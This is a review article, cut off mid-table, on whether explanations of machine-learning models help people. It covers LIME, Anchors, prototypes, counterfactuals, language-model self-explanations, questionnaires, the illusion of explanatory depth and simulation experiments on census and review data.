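# Do explanations of AI models help people? What studies with human participants have found

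## What counts as an explanation, and what it means for one to help

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine-learning research that tries to show people why a model produced its output. Most modern models do far too much arithmetic for anyone to follow, so researchers have devised methods that give people something shorter, such as a few words that influenced the output, a rule or a comparable case. In this field, an explanation is any information a person gets about why a model produced an output, beyond the output itself.

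Explanations of AI models are meant to help people. An explanation could help a doctor judge whether to believe a program's diagnosis of flu, or show a rejected loan applicant what to change. Researchers test whether explanations help by showing some people only the model's output and others the output with an explanation, then comparing how well the two groups do. The results depend a good deal on the kind of explanation people saw and on what the researchers counted as help.

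### One prediction, explained five ways

A much-used dataset makes the kinds of explanation easy to compare. In 1996 Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated about 50,000 records from the US census database to a public repository (*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, 2022). Each record describes one person by attributes such as age, education, occupation and marital status, and the model predicts whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. The cut-off is rather arbitrary. According to *Retiring Adult* (2021), the median US income in 1994 was $26,000 and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile, so a program that answered "no" for everybody would be right about three times in four. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) still uses the same kind of question, with a newer census dataset, to illustrate its proposals.

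One record comes from Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. It describes a single white woman of 22, a high-school graduate who works 45 hours a week in a service job for a private employer. Their model, which was right on 82% of test records, predicted that she earned $50,000 or less. Why? (Different research groups trained different models on this data, so what follows shows what each kind of explanation looks like and does not describe one single model.)

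A *feature attribution* scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For this woman it might put a large negative score on "single" and a small positive one on "45 hours"; those two scores are invented. One well-known way to compute them is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. It makes many altered copies of the record, collects the model's prediction for each, and weights the copies by how close they are to the original. It then fits a linear formula with only a few features to those predictions, minimising

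$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $f$ is the model, $g$ is the linear formula, $z$ is an altered copy ($z'$ is the same copy in a simplified form that people can read) and $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that shrinks with distance from the original record $x$. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. The model as a whole may be very far from linear. LIME only assumes that it is roughly linear close to this one record, and where even that is false, Ribeiro and colleagues warn, there may be no faithful linear explanation to find.

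A *rule* gives conditions that are enough to determine the prediction. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines an anchor as a set of conditions under which the model's prediction stays the same with high probability (95% in the paper's experiments) however the rest of the record varies. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) applied an earlier version of the method to the census data and produced a rule that would cover the 22-year-old: if a person has no education beyond high school, the model predicts $50,000 or less. People can tell exactly when a rule applies, which they cannot do with LIME's weights, but a rule gives no information about anyone who falls outside it.

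An explanation can also be a *similar case*, or prototype. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, built a network that learns 20 prototypes for each of the two income classes, finds the one nearest to a new record and predicts that prototype's class. People then see the prototype along with up to six scores for the features that drove the match. The model itself decides by this comparison, whereas LIME and Anchors explain a finished model from outside. The prototype network was slightly less accurate than an ordinary network on the same data (81.9% against 83.5%).

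*Counterfactuals* are altered inputs that get the opposite output. Mothilal and colleagues search for several at once, rewarding records that stay close to the original and differ from one another. For the 22-year-old they found these four, all of which the model put above $50,000:

| | Hours | Education | Occupation | Employer | Age | Marital status | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 | High school | Service | Private | 22 | Single | Female |
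| 1 | same | Master's | same | same | 65 | Married | Male |
| 2 | same | Doctorate | same | Self-employed | 34 | same | same |
| 3 | 33 | same | White-collar | same | 47 | Married | same |
| 4 | 57 | Professional school | same | same | same | Married | same |

Every row correctly reports the model's output for that record, but the rows are less useful as advice to the woman. She cannot choose to be 65, and Mothilal and colleagues suspect that marriage appears only because married people in the data tend to earn more.

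Finally, a language model can read the record as text, make the prediction and write out its own reasons. These reasons are called a *self-explanation*, and they may come before the answer (a chain of thought) or after it (post hoc). *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (2025) gives language models this kind of task and includes the census data among its tests. Self-explanations are the easiest kind of explanation to read, but also the hardest to verify. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the model generates a self-explanation by the same process as the prediction, with no separate access to information about how it reached that prediction.

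### Convincing, accurate and useful

People can judge an explanation good for largely unrelated reasons. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to humans, from *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) makes explicit that an explanation can be plausible even when the model is wrong. Usefulness is a third property. An explanation is useful to someone if they do a particular task better with it than without it.

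A language model can give an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026), researchers gave a model 20 small datasets with two input features each and asked for both predictions and the rule behind them. Two features are few enough to plot the boundary the rule implies and compare it with the boundary in the data. On 6 datasets both the predictions and the rule fitted the data, and on 10 neither did. On the other 4, the predictions largely fitted, but the rule implied a different boundary, even though it sounded sensible. Anyone who saw the rule alongside the good predictions in those 4 cases would have had good reason to believe it.

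An explanation can be faithful to a model without being very useful, as one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples from census data shows. Their model gave a 57% probability that a married blue-collar man with a high-school education, aged between 29 and 37, earned over $50,000. Almost any change to his record would flip the prediction, so the anchor rule needed nine conditions, including his race, sex, country and capital losses. The rule accurately describes the model but tells a reader almost nothing except that the man is a borderline case.

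Explanations that people find convincing can also fail to produce a detectable benefit. Hase and Bansal combined the output of several methods into a composite explanation, and students working with the census data gave it an average of 5.1 out of 7 for showing the reasons behind the model's predictions. Their accuracy at predicting the model rose by only 0.33 percentage points. The 95% interval runs about ten points either way, so a worthwhile gain or loss remains possible, but the high rating wasn't evidence of a gain. An imperfect explanation can still help with a particular task. LIME clearly helped on the same data, even though it works by approximation and, as Mothilal and colleagues stress, such approximations aren't guaranteed to be faithful to the model.

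Researchers disagree about how faithful self-explanations are in general. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) identifies the central difficulty as the lack of any record of a model's true reasons to check its explanations against, so researchers have to use indirect tests. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) tested whether models behave consistently with their own explanations. Consistency varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation, and they concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that other language models predicted a model's behaviour better when given its self-explanations, with absolute gains of 3.8 to 10.8%. However, that result doesn't show whether the explanations would also help people.

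### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people at all

That gap between programs and people is one reason *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) is still a useful starting point. It sorts evaluations into three levels by who takes part and what they do.

Doshi-Velez and Kim call the most demanding level of evaluation application-grounded. At this level, the intended users do the real job. If a method is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to diagnose patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such studies to compare the method's explanations with ones written by humans, since a method may be better than no explanation and still be much less helpful than a colleague. These studies need a lot of the users' time, which is expensive.

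Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real people on a simplified task. Participants can be members of the public, and they might choose the better of two explanations or predict what the model will output. Experiments in which people guess incomes from 1994 census records belong in this category, because no one does that task as a job. These studies can isolate a general question, such as which explanations people can understand in a hurry, but they don't show whether the answer holds in a real setting such as a hospital.

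In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers try to improve a measurable stand-in for quality, such as the number of features in a formula or the depth of a decision tree, without testing on people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the stand-in tracks something people benefit from. Researchers often skip that step, sometimes using a simulated participant, which is a program that takes the person's place.

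Results from simulated participants can depend heavily on how researchers assume people behave. Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with Anchors on the census data. It was obvious how to simulate a person using an Anchors rule, who would predict when its conditions held and otherwise abstain, but not how to simulate a person using LIME. A naive participant who applied one record's LIME weights to every other record was right about 80% of the time, against roughly 96% for anchors. The researchers also simulated a cautious participant who predicted only when the weights pointed strongly one way, and tuned the degree of caution on the test data until LIME matched the anchors' precision. That participant could predict more of the census records than the one using anchors, though they acknowledge that no real person could do such tuning.

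### Four things a study can measure

Studies with human participants can measure whether an explanation helps people predict the model, make better decisions with the model's help, detect its errors, or correct it. An explanation can easily improve one of these without improving the others, so they don't all measure a single quantity called understanding.

Suppose someone has learned from a rule that the model predicts a low income for nearly everyone who has never married. They can now predict the model's outputs very well. They would expect a low prediction for an unmarried surgeon, but the rule contains no information about what the surgeon actually earns. To catch the model's error, they need to know something about surgeons and trust that knowledge over the model. People can also get answers right without understanding anything about the model. A participant who copies every output of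 the census model will be right 82% of the time, quite possibly more often than if they had relied on their own guesses.

Detecting a fault and repairing it are also different skills. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. Using LIME, they found that it was relying on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The fault is obvious once people see this, but deleting the headers is not enough to repair it, because the classifier then relies on the names of frequent posters.

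*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence that these measures diverge. In a series of randomised experiments with 3,800 participants, the researchers varied how many features a model used and whether people could see its workings, while keeping its predictions the same. People who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its output, so a study that measured only prediction would have concluded that transparency helped. But they were no better at following the model when doing so would have helped them, and transparency made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's sizable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

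### How many methods anyone tests on people

Most papers on explanation methods probably contain none of these measurements. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a large database of academic literature, for titles and abstracts that contained "XAI", or that put a word like "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" beside "AI" or "machine learning". They found 18,254 papers, excluding reviews, workshop papers and anything not in English. Of these, 253 also mentioned human testing, in phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Three people scored each of the 253 by hand and found that 128 reported a test with people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254. Another 109 reported no such test, and 16 were off topic.

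That percentage is very likely too low. Nobody read the other 18,001 papers, so an experiment that the authors described only in the body of a paper counted as no experiment. The filter is also narrow: "user study" and "participants" are not among its terms. The abstract of *Anchors*, which reports a user study, would not pass it. (It would not pass the broader search either, so that paper drops out of both counts.)

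Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. But two of the smaller reviews they cite suggest a higher share. Nauta and colleagues found in 2023 that one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences had evaluated their method with users. Wells and Bednarz found no user testing in 17 of 25 papers on explanations for reinforcement learning, so at most 8 had any. In a third review, however, Miller and colleagues found no empirical testing in any of 23 papers from a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. All three reviews covered narrower pools, so the share across the whole field is unknown, but none of these counts suggests that most papers test with users.

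The 128 papers that did involve people vary a lot in quality. Thirteen do not report how many people took part. Many recruited college students, even though the tools in this field are often meant for pilots, doctors or security analysts. In many of the 128, the evaluation was essentially a yes-or-no question about whether participants thought the explanation was explainable.

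## Ratings, questionnaires and interviews

The easiest way to find out whether an explanation helped someone is to ask them. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) wrote two questionnaires for an explainable-AI programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. One measures satisfaction with an explanation and the other trust in the system. Later researchers have adapted both. *Features of Explainability* (2022), for instance, reworded them for people using an app.

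### What the questionnaires ask

Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which people feel that they understand the system. Participants rate their agreement with eight statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The first is "From the explanation, I understand how the [software, algorithm, tool] works." Others describe the explanation as complete, detailed enough or useful to the person's goals. The last is that the explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the tool. People can sincerely agree with this last statement without being able to make that judgment. An experimenter could test whether they can by showing them a mixture of right and wrong outputs.

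The trust questionnaire also has eight statements, such as "I am confident in the [tool]" and "I am wary of the [tool]" (agreeing with the second lowers the score). Another is that the person can count on the tool to be correct all the time. No real model is, so someone who understands the model well should disagree, which lowers their trust score. A high score is therefore not a good result in itself. Hoffman and colleagues want people to trust a system on the tasks it does well and mistrust it on others. They also recommend measuring trust repeatedly, because it changes as people watch the system succeed and fail.

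How good are these questionnaires? For the satisfaction scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting to judge whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary. They dropped one about irrelevant details, which many people found confusing. On an agreement index running from −1 to 1, raters with doctorates averaged 0.43, a little short of the 0.50 that Hoffman and colleagues cite as the minimum, while computer scientists averaged 0.60. The researchers also calculated Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of whether the statements in a questionnaire hang together:

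$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{i}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of statements, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of people's scores on statement $i$, and $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2$ is the variance of their total scores. Alpha is close to 1 when people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the rest. The satisfaction scale got 0.86, which is high. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), which paired the satisfaction scale with a different trust questionnaire, reports 0.73 for the trust statements and 0.68 for the distrust statements. A high alpha means the statements measure something in common, which could just be a general liking for the explanation.

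Hoffman and colleagues then had eight students and junior researchers rate good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technology, such as how cruise control works. The bad ones were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference but only marginally significant with so few people (p < .08). Eight statements worth five points each can total at most 40, so the participants presumably filled in a longer version. Hoffman and colleagues did not test the trust scale this way, but they argue that it is reliable because it overlaps with older trust scales that are reliable.

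So researchers can probably use the satisfaction scale to distinguish a careful explanation from a sabotaged one. Hoffman and colleagues only hypothesize that people who give higher scores also perform better. They propose that satisfying explanations give people an accurate picture of the system, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance.

### What only the person can report

For some purposes, no method is better than asking people, because the aim is to learn what they feel or want. A lender might reasonably care whether a rejected loan applicant feels fairly treated, even if the explanation changes nothing else. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) report a related point from the computer scientist Ed Felten in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*. People may understand how an algorithm works and still want to know how its decisions fit with a legal or moral code. Even an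 applicant who could predict the algorithm's decisions perfectly might want that explanation.

Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the most powerful and direct test of a system may be how easily its intended users adopt it. The developers of early medical programs found that doctors would not accept a computer's diagnosis without reasons, so they built the first AI systems that gave explanations. An accurate program cannot help patients if doctors ignore it. But adoption is only good if the program deserves to be used, and Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that many people may adopt a system because of a shallow explanation.

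Interviews can also reveal reasons that researchers didn't think to include in a questionnaire. Hoffman and colleagues list several ways to find out how a person thinks a system works. The person can think aloud while working, describe their reasoning afterwards, draw a diagram or look for mistakes in somebody else's explanation. These methods can give different results. In one study they cite, people who drew better diagrams were no better at predicting what the system would do. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one method, and Mueller and colleagues single out prediction tasks followed by an interview as promising.

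### Preferences and performance on the same task

None of this justifies using ratings as a substitute for measuring performance, as researchers often do. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested that substitution directly. Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food, with a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 75% of the time. For half of the photographs, it explained its judgement by showing four other plates it had classed as similar, and for the other half it listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

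In one experiment, 183 people did a proxy task, an artificial task that stands in for the real one. They saw the plate's true fat content and the explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, 102 different people judged the fat content themselves. Eighteen had no help, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation (the *prediction-only condition*), and 65 saw recommendations with both kinds of explanation.

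| | Predicting the AI: examples | Predicting the AI: ingredients | Judging the food: examples | Judging the food: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI made an error | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People predicting the AI's answers preferred explanations that gave examples, while people judging the food preferred lists of ingredients. A designer who relied on preferences from the prediction task, which was a proxy for real use, would have chosen the explanation that actual users liked less.

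The actual users liked and trusted the ingredient explanations more, but were worse at catching the AI's errors with them. When the AI was wrong, users gave the right answer 48% of the time with ingredients and 63% of the time with examples. When it was right, the two were close (81% and 78%), so overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

Although the ratings were misleading about which explanation to give, they were right about whether to explain at all. People who saw explanations trusted the AI more than people who saw bare recommendations, found it more helpful, and were also more accurate (74% against 68%). The accuracy gain is less secure than its p-value of .02 suggests, because only 19 people saw bare recommendations, and the degrees of freedom imply that the researchers treated all 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. Their comparison of examples with ingredients avoids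 this problem, since each of the 65 participants saw both. Buçinca and colleagues also repeated the two experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that preferences flipped because the tasks required different amounts of mental effort. People predicting the AI had to study the explanation, and 61% of them said that the ingredient lists took more thought. People judging the food could accept the recommendation without studying the explanation, and may have assumed that an AI that names ingredients is competent. This is plausible, but nobody measured how closely participants read the explanations. The experiments also differed in pay and slightly in the wording of the explanations, so the task may not be the whole cause.

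A third study makes the effort account a little more likely and raises a problem for interviews. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, judged the food while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples and ten found them easier to understand. Their answers matched those of the people who had predicted the AI, not those of the people who had done the same task in silence. Buçinca and colleagues think that talking made participants examine explanations they would otherwise have skimmed. The match could be a coincidence, since the study had only 11 people and their background differed from that of the earlier participants. If it isn't, asking people to think aloud changes the behaviour researchers want to observe.

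### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also misjudge their own understanding, as psychologists had documented well before anyone applied the finding to AI. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people believe they understand how things work in much more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items such as zips and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. Participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge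 of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

Part of the problem may be that the question is ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can mean "How do I operate it?" or "What happens inside it?", and that people may answer the easier version. The first statement on the satisfaction scale has the same ambiguity. Someone might agree that they understand how a loan model works because they know that red means higher risk.

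Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people using a loan model of roughly that kind. The model predicted the risk that a borrower would default, using seven features, and the researchers explained it with SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method. SHAP divides the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the features, so that

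$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted risk for borrower $x$, $\phi_0$ is the average risk (32% here) and $\phi_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$. Having three or more dependents, for example, took 7 percentage points off one borrower's risk. Participants saw 16 loan requests in a spreadsheet, with each cell red or blue according to whether it raised or lowered the risk.

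The researchers told participants what the ratings meant. A 1 meant that they could name the model's features, a 4 that they understood the features' relative importance, and a 7 that they also understood the effects of particular values and how these interact. One group of 107 worked online, and began with a spreadsheet that had no explanations. Another group of 40 did the tasks over video with a moderator and started with the explanations. Both groups then described the model's behaviour in writing, took an eight-question test on what it would predict, and saw their results. Their average ratings of their own understanding were:

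| | Without explanations | With explanations | After writing | After the test | After the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online (107 people) | 4.33 | 4.75 | 4.61 | 4.63 | 3.64 |
| With a moderator (40 people) | n/a | 4.60 | 3.95 | 4.10 | 3.73 |

The online group rated their understanding at 4.75 straight after the explanations, but by the end they rated it lower than they had before seeing any. A researcher who gave them only the questionnaire straight after the explanations would have concluded that the explanations worked. Their test scores suggest that the final rating was more accurate, since they got 2.66 out of 8 questions right on average, compared with about 1.86 for guessing.

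The study has weaker evidence on whether the explanations taught people anything. Every participant saw the explanations before taking the test, so there is no baseline score to compare with 2.66. The initial rise from 4.33 to 4.75 may be partly due to the extra time people spent with the data. The final drop is not very surprising, since most participants had just learned that they got more than half the questions wrong.

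The moderated group's drop after writing is more interesting, because nobody had told them they were wrong. Writing lowered the ratings of 48% of the moderated group but only 25% of the online group, who spent less time on it. Some of the drop could still be a general loss of confidence, rather than the discovery of a specific gap in people's understanding of the loan model. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that explaining one phenomenon can expose the illusion of understanding an unrelated one.

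Professional experience does not seem to stop people from accepting explanations uncritically. Chromik and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, who observed data scientists and machine-learning engineers using interpretability tools. The participants took the tools' visual explanations at face value and failed to use them effectively to uncover problems in the data or the model. Chromik and colleagues also cite an evaluation of explanations for fraud detection, in which users did not question the explanations even when the researchers provoked them to.

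*Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, a conference poster by Aslanov (2025), reports that interacting with ChatGPT magnifies the illusion of understanding. The poster concerns people's sense that they can explain phenomena in general, not their understanding of the model.

### Whether trust scores predict behaviour

There is only poor evidence that people's trust in an AI system predicts what they will do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of research on decisions made with AI, found that recent experiments give little support for using trust scores to judge *appropriate reliance*, which means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. According to the review, the two can differ because people may highly trust a system that agrees with them without ever assessing its advice, and people who distrust a system may have to rely on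 it anyway.

A simpler problem is that a trust score is one number for the whole system, whereas appropriate reliance depends on telling good advice from bad case by case. Someone who trusts an AI completely will follow all of its advice, good and bad. A trust scale could therefore accurately predict how often people follow an AI without predicting how many of its errors they catch. The food experiment fits this pattern, since people with the more trusted explanation were at least as accurate when the AI was right but clearly less accurate when it was wrong.

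Explanations can also raise trust that a model doesn't deserve. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which all participants judged the same biased model. Those who saw misleading explanations trusted it almost ten times as much as those whose explanations revealed the bias. The misleading explanations would therefore have scored much higher on a trust questionnaire. People's confidence in themselves is no more reliable as a measure. In work by Green and Chen, which Buçinca and colleagues also cite, participants who were more confident in their performance tended to perform worse.

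Raees and Papangelis's review can't show how closely trust and behaviour are related, because they selected papers for having an objective measure of appropriate reliance, not for comparing that measure with trust scores. Of 729 search results, 22 met their criteria. Twenty of those also used subjective measures, so most researchers who track what people do with an AI's advice still ask them about it.

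## Experiments on predicting a classifier's output

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. Researchers can therefore test understanding by showing people an input and having them guess the model's output, instead of asking them how well they understand the model. *Simulatability* is how well a person can predict a model's outputs. The test is easiest to mark with a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a few fixed categories, because each guess either matches the model's category or doesn't.

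The neural networks in these experiments mostly use designs from 2014 to 2019 and are far smaller than current ones. The results still matter because if explanations don't help people predict the output of a model that only adds up a weight for each word, there is little reason to expect them to help with a far more complex one.

### How a simulation test works

Hase and Bansal ran two kinds of test in 2020, using census records and one-sentence film reviews that a network classed as positive or negative. In *forward simulation*, people predict the model's output on new inputs. Their version had four phases:

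1. Participants studied 16 examples, each with the true answer and the model's prediction but no explanation.
2. They put the examples away and predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on how much time they had.
3. They went back to the same 16 examples, which now came with explanations.
4. They predicted the model's output for the same new inputs again, still with no explanations of those inputs.

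In *counterfactual simulation*, people see one input and its output, then predict the output on a changed version of that input. For the census records, a program changed between one and three attributes at random. For the film reviews, it swapped up to five words for similar words. Participants worked through 16 or 32 of these pairs without explanations, then did the same pairs again with an explanation of the model's prediction for the original version. (Doshi-Velez and Kim had suggested that people make the changes themselves, and *Rules or Weights?* (2026) still uses "counterfactual simulation" for a task like that. Hase and Bansal supplied the changes because that was easier to do at scale.)

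In both tests the effect of an explanation is

$$\text{effect} = \text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}$$

so a participant who predicts 20 of 32 outputs correctly at first and 24 with explanations has gained 12.5 percentage points.

### Four faults and how to remove them

People can easily score well on a simulation test for reasons other than understanding the model, and Hase and Bansal designed their test to rule out four of those reasons.

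An explanation of the test input can reveal the model's output. LIME's explanations, for example, include its own estimate of that output, which participants could use as their answer. Hase and Bansal therefore explained only the 16 study examples in the forward test, and only the original version of each input in the counterfactual test. They list three earlier studies in which people predicted the model's outputs for the same inputs that were explained.

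People also learn from examples without explanations. In the forward test, Hase and Bansal's students correctly predicted the classifier's output about 70% of the time before they had seen any explanations. Without that baseline, an experimenter might have credited the explanations with all of the students' accuracy.

Participants can succeed by guessing the true answer. The census model was right on 83% of records, so a good judge of incomes could predict its output well without knowing anything about the model. Hase and Bansal chose test inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, and someone who always gave the true answer would score only 50%. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) used language models in place of people. On film reviews balanced in the same way, the language models mostly relied on the review's actual sentiment and matched the classifier only 45 to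 53% of the time.

Finally, letting participants skip items favours explanations that rarely apply. A rule with nine conditions covers very few cases, but a participant who answers only when it applies will nearly always be right. Hase and Bansal therefore required participants to answer every item.

Because of the balancing, the census model was wrong in half of the cases participants saw. Normally it is wrong in about one in six, so these scores don't measure how often people would predict its output correctly in ordinary use.

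Hase and Bansal did not remove a fifth fault. They write that any improvement must come from the explanations, but Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object that the same people always took the test first without explanations and then with them. Seeing the 16 examples a second time might help by itself. Checking this would require a group that goes through everything twice and never sees an explanation. Practice would probably inflate the gains, so this objection weakens Hase and Bansal's positive results more than their negative ones.

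Later researchers have adopted these controls unevenly. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a preregistered experiment, participants predicted how an AI classified graphs of data over time, without seeing its explanations during the test. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants predicted a text classifier's output with the explanation in front of them, on items where the models were right 80 to 90% of the time. These participants could have done well by reading the answer off the explanation, or by ignoring it and classifying the text correctly.

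### Two gains in twenty comparisons

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice and the researchers excluded a few, so the results cover 39 tests and 2,166 responses. The study compared LIME, Anchors, prototypes, the composite and a "decision boundary" method, which shows an input being edited in small steps until the prediction reverses. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the 95% margin of error. The first two columns of results combine both kinds of test and the last two combine both datasets, so each response counts twice.

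| | Census records | Film reviews | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | **+11.3** ± 8.8 | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototypes | +1.7 ± 10.1 | +3.7 ± 9.7 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5** ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −1.9 ± 13.3 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +0.3 ± 10.3 | +3.8 ± 11.1 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

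Only the two results in bold are statistically significant: LIME on the census records (+11.25 points, p = .014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (+9.53 points, p = .032). But in twenty comparisons you would expect about one to reach p < .05 by chance, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

The results also don't show that the other explanations had no effect. Of the 18 remaining intervals, 16 include a gain of ten points, which would be a useful improvement. The intervals are wide because the experiment was small. The ten combinations of method and dataset had 39 tests in total, so most were tested with only a handful of students. Hase and Bansal's results do rule out that these methods reliably produce very large improvements.

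Memory may explain the prototype result. Participants had the prototype beside the input in the counterfactual test, but had to recall it in the forward test. Some complained that they couldn't remember what they had learned.

Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that people who gave an explanation a higher rating were more likely to be right in the counterfactual test. A rise from 4 to 5 on the seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for the reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for the census records. They caution that this doesn't show there is no relationship. Both ranges include a gain of about five points, which would make the ratings quite useful.

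### The "bittersweet" review

One item from the counterfactual test shows how explanations can fail even when people read them properly. The original review was "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the model classed as positive. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and "rich with human events" with "vibrant with devoid events", and the model classed it as negative. After seeing the explanations, participants predicted this correctly in only 7 of 13 responses, and none of the explanation methods improved on their earlier answers.

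The Anchors explanation was a rule that if a review contains "bittersweet", the model will probably class it as positive. But the altered review doesn't contain "bittersweet", so the rule gives no information about how the model will class it.

LIME started from a baseline of 0.91 and listed five words, each with a weight smaller than 0.04. Three of these were the words that changed. Without those three, the total is still above 0.8, so a participant who did the sum would have confidently given the wrong answer.

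The decision boundary method produced a third review, which the model classed as negative, about a film that was "sappy" and "unique with human events". This would help only if participants knew whether the model treated "teary" and "sappy" alike. The prototype was a review of another film whose screenplay had "sappier elements". No important words were marked in it, so people had to guess what the two reviews had in common.

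Participants needed to know which words were *necessary* for the positive prediction, meaning that changing them would undo it. Anchors is designed to find sufficient words instead. LIME could in principle have found the necessary words, but missed them here. In fairness to all of the methods, nobody would write "vibrant with devoid events" in a real review. Hase and Bansal accept this, but reply that the model will still classify such a sentence, and that they want to test whether people can predict all of its behaviour.

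### Letting people experiment on the model

Perhaps 16 fixed examples are too few to learn from. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave 173 online workers much more to learn from. The models judged whether hotel reviews were fake or genuine. People get this right only about 60% of the time, so they can't predict a model's output very well by judging the reviews themselves.

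For each of 20 training reviews, participants guessed the model's output, saw the answer, and then rewrote the review to lower the model's confidence. The prediction, confidence and highlighted words updated as they typed. A test review without highlights followed every two training reviews, so that participants had less to remember. Each participant saw the model's output for an average of about 225 different texts.

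One model was linear, meaning it adds up a weight for each word. The other was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Some participants saw words highlighted by LIME or by integrated gradients, a feature attribution method that tracks how the output changes as the input goes gradually from blank to the real one. For two more groups, the researchers trained a linear model to imitate BERT and highlighted words according to that model's weights. One of those groups also got a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each verdict.

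| Model | Explanation during training | Correct predictions | Test reviews flipped by editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1% | 15.0% |
| Linear | Word weights | 54.5% | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
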